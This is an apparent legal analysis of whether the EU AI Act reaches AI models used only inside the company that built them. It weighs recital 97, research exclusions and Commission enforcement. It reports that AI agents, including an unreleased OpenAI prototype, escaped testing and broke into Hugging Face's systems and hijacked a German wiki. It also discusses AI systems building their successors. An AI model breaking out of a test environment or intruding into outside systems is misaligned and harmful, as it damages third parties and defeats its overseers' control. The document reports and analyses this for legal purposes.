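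If a company doesn't answer one of the letters, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply, according to Euractiv. Inaccurate answers can also lead to fines, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream firms, but its capacity is limited. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of its staff work on AI safety.

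The requests are a preliminary step, and no fine has been publicly announced. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The incidents happened during testing, so it is unclear whether the Act covered the models.

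## Models used only inside the company that built them

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during testing. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and an "internal-only research prototype" that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The prototype had "the broadest confirmed role", according to an OpenAI technical report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The incident raises the question of whether the AI Act applied to the prototype.

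If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market in July, its provider's duties extended to in-house testing, because the Commission considers development and use part of a model's lifecycle. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible reason for the difference is that Sol was involved in this incident, while a future one might involve only an unreleased model.

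Under the Commission's one-model rule, the prototype is already on the market if it came from the same large pre-training run as a model Europeans can use. OpenAI's July statement doesn't identify the prototype's pre-training run. It is harder to decide whether a model is on the market if it has its own pre-training run and nobody outside the company ever uses it.

### The ninth example and the exemption behind it

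The Commission's ninth example of placing on the market covers a model that a company uses internally, if the work is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights in the Union. The example mirrors an exemption in recital 97, under which the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect anyone's rights.

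The Commission in effect treats a model that fails the exemption as placed on the market, which is open to challenge because Article 3(9) still requires a first making available on the Union market. The wording of the example is also too broad. The Commission added "in the Union" to the condition about rights but not to the one about third parties. Read literally, the example covers a Texan company that runs a model in Texas to serve Texan customers, which can't be right under Article 3(9).

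Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. This wording comes directly after the exemption, so it probably limits the exemption. If so, a company couldn't rely on the exemption for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even if it used the model only for harmless office work. A developer would answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply on other grounds.

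### Three in-house models

Suppose a developer uses its own model to rank job applicants for its Dublin office. The ranking influences who gets an interview, so it can affect applicants' rights to equal treatment and data protection. On the Commission's reading, the developer has placed the model on the market. If the tool ranked only applicants in Texas, it would not affect anyone's rights in the Union. The Act also treats recruitment systems as high-risk, so separate rules cover the Dublin screening tool, although the Digital Omnibus has postponed them.

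An assistant that drafts internal reports and summarises work is the standard example of an exempt model. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide, uses almost the same example. The assistant can lose the exemption, even with no change to the model, if support staff start using it to write answers to customers, because it may then become essential to the service. Weil also describes a model that staff at a financial technology company use for investment recommendations. Clients never use the model themselves, but Weil considers it in scope because the service depends on it and it affects them.

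A model that helps to build its successor, for example by writing training code, generating data and running experiments, is much harder to classify. Pistillo notes that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models, has already improved the training of those models. But Gemini is on the market anyway, so this example doesn't show how the Act treats a model that stays in-house. That depends mainly on what "essential" means.

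The argument for coverage is that the successor is a product, and that the developer could not have built it in anything like its final form without the older model. The developer has three answers:

- The recital refers to processes essential for *providing* a product, and the company no longer needs the older model once customers are using the new one.
- Human engineers could have done the same work more slowly, which makes the older model useful but not essential.
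- While the work is going on, there may be no product at all. If the company later cancels the successor, the older model was never essential to anything it sold.

The wording seems to favour the developer as long as people could still do the work in a reasonable time. That condition becomes harder to meet as models do more of the research. The purpose of the safety duties also favours covering internal models. Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the possible systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk.

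### Pistillo's case for coverage

Pistillo makes the most detailed case for applying the Act to in-house models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* summarised the first version in December 2025, and Pistillo revised it in May 2026. Part of the motivation is that companies often use their best models in-house first. Pistillo cites OpenAI's use of GPT-4 for six months before its release, and an estimate by the evaluation group METR that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

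One argument is that in-house use is itself a form of placing on the market. Article 3(10) covers supply for "use" in the course of a commercial activity. The EU's 2023 deforestation law defines commercial activity to include use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". If the term has the same meaning in the AI Act, a company that gives a model to its own staff has supplied it. Pistillo considers this the weaker argument because it blurs the line between placing on the market and putting into service.

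The comparison with the deforestation law may even weaken the argument, because that law's definition expressly includes a company's own use and Article 3(10) does not. Internal use would also be hard to treat as supply, since supply requires at least two persons under the Blue Guide.

Pistillo's stronger argument relies on the rule about a provider's own model in its own system:

1. A model can do little on its own, so a company that wants to use one in-house builds it into a system with an interface, tools and access permissions.
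2. The company puts that system into service when it starts using it in the Union.
3. Under recital 97, a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once the provider has put the system containing it into service.

This would leave out only bare models, which have few practical uses. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on specialised models but not those built on more capable general-purpose ones. Pistillo overstates the problem a little, since the rules for systems apply whatever model they contain. But most of those rules concern listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, which do not include building AI models.

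The bigger problem is the exemption for internal use, which Pistillo addresses only in a footnote. An in-house office assistant satisfies all three steps, but under the exemption its provider may still have no obligations. Integrating a model into a system therefore can't be enough by itself to trigger the Act, and Pistillo's conclusion that in-house deployment does so is too broad for models.

But the exemption also supports Pistillo's argument. If in-house use never counted as placing a model on the market, there would have been little reason to exempt part of it. For most models, the integration argument then leads to roughly the same result as the ninth example. It may go further for models with systemic risk. If the word "always" removes the exemption for them, the Act would cover an in-house research agent built on such a model, whether or not the agent was essential.

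All of this depends on recital 97. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. Pistillo relies on related case law to reject a generous reading of recital 109 that would exempt more research than the Act's articles do. A developer could use the same case law against recital 97, because the definitions in Articles 3(9) and 3(10) mention neither integration nor a company's own use.

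Andrš also thinks the Act may cover models that a company never releases, and warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope. Whether the Act covers them matters especially for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help. Much of that work would happen in-house, so a law that applied only to released models could miss it.

### The case against coverage

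The main textual argument against covering these models is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for AI systems. Pistillo tentatively suggests that legislators saw no need to mention it for models because a model in use is normally part of a system. That explanation is possible, but it is a weak justification for fining a company.

Asked whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, Weil answers "Generally, no." But Weil attaches the same two conditions as the Commission, and says that a company that fails either one is a provider. Weil and Pistillo therefore disagree partly about the starting point. Pistillo presumes that the Act covers in-house use and looks for exceptions, while Weil presumes that it doesn't. They could easily reach different results on a research agent, though Weil doesn't discuss that case or the recital's sentence on systemic risk.

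California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. The AI Act has no such provision. Huxiu suggests that a new legal category, "quasi-provider", may emerge for companies that are still training or testing a model, which implies that the current definition of "provider" doesn't clearly cover them.

### The research exclusions

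Even if in-house use can count as placing a model on the market, a developer may be able to rely on one of three exclusions.

| Provision | What it excludes | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development | Scientific research must be the sole purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service | Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded |
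| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market | It ends when the model is placed on the market |

AI research aimed at products probably doesn't qualify for the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6). Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented research", which stays outside the Act only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market. The Act doesn't define either kind of research.

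Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes developing a product and scaling up its production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Making better use of the company's chips, or fixing weaknesses in its current AI systems, would be product-oriented research.

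This analogy is more useful for the purpose of research than for its scale, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne and, as Pistillo acknowledges, some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. EU data protection law defines scientific research more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. Developers would prefer that definition, but it would largely erase the distinction in recital 25.

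Article 2(8) covers work on a model, not work done with it. In the successor example, it covers developing the new model. The older model is a tool in that work, and Article 2(8) no longer applies to it once the company has put it into service. Article 3(63) is less clear, because a model "used for" research could be either the tool or the thing being studied. But its exception applies only before the model is placed on the market, so it depends on the original dispute about whether that has happened.

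The wording of two exclusions gives some support to the view that the Act covers models used only inside the company that built them. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both refer to models being put into service, although the Act defines that term only for systems. Excluding models put into service for scientific research would make more sense if the Act could cover models put into service for other purposes. However, the wording may just be loose drafting.

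OpenAI's prototype fits the exclusions better than a working research agent would, because OpenAI describes it as a research model and was testing it at the time. But the prototype escaped the test, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exception for real-world testing applies when a model leaves a closed environment and affects real systems. Article 3(57) defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly.

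Even if the prototype lost the exclusion, that would not place it on the market, because breaking into a company's servers does not supply the company with a model. The Act therefore probably didn't apply to the prototype, unless the prototype shared a pre-training run with a model on the EU market or OpenAI also used it in a working in-house system in the EU.

### Staff outside the Union

Under Article 3(11), a company's own use of an AI system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union". This limit matters because many leading developers are American. If a Californian company gives engineers in Dublin a research agent, it has put the system into service there, and Pistillo's integration argument applies to the model inside. The argument does not apply if only staff in San Francisco can use the agent.

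Pistillo points to two other rules that could apply. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union, which could include a Dublin office that uses an in-house coding agent. Article 2(1)(c), the rule on output used in the Union, could apply if the agent runs in California and the company sends its research results to Dublin. Both rules concern AI systems, and neither makes the model count as placed on the market, so they don't by themselves create a duty to evaluate the model or report incidents involving it.

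Company structure may also matter. If the Dublin office is a separate subsidiary, a Californian parent that gives it access to a model has arguably supplied the model to another legal person, which looks more like ordinary supply than own use. The guidelines don't address transfers within a group.

A developer that wants to stay outside the Act could therefore limit an in-house model to staff outside the Union. If a successor to that model later launches in the Union, the Commission might argue that the in-house model was essential to a product there. But that argument reads Article 3(9) too broadly, because the article requires the in-house model itself to be made available on the Union market.

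### The Commission's position so far

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the break-in (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In Dublin in October, Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to enforce the Act.

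Her remarks don't settle whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The requests don't settle the question either, because both companies also provide released models, and the AI Office can ask about those without taking a position on the prototype.

OpenAI has also filed an incident report in the EU about agents that took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said publicly whether those agents ran on a model outside the Act's scope. A company might file such a report as a precaution, so the filing is only weak evidence that OpenAI accepts a duty to report incidents involving unreleased models.

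In September, lawmakers and legal experts told MLex that the incidents raised the question of whether the EU should update the Act to cover risks from technology still in testing. An amendment could end the dispute by adding in-house use to the events that trigger the Act's rules for models. Without one, the Commission would have to defend the ninth example before the Court of Justice if a developer challenged it.
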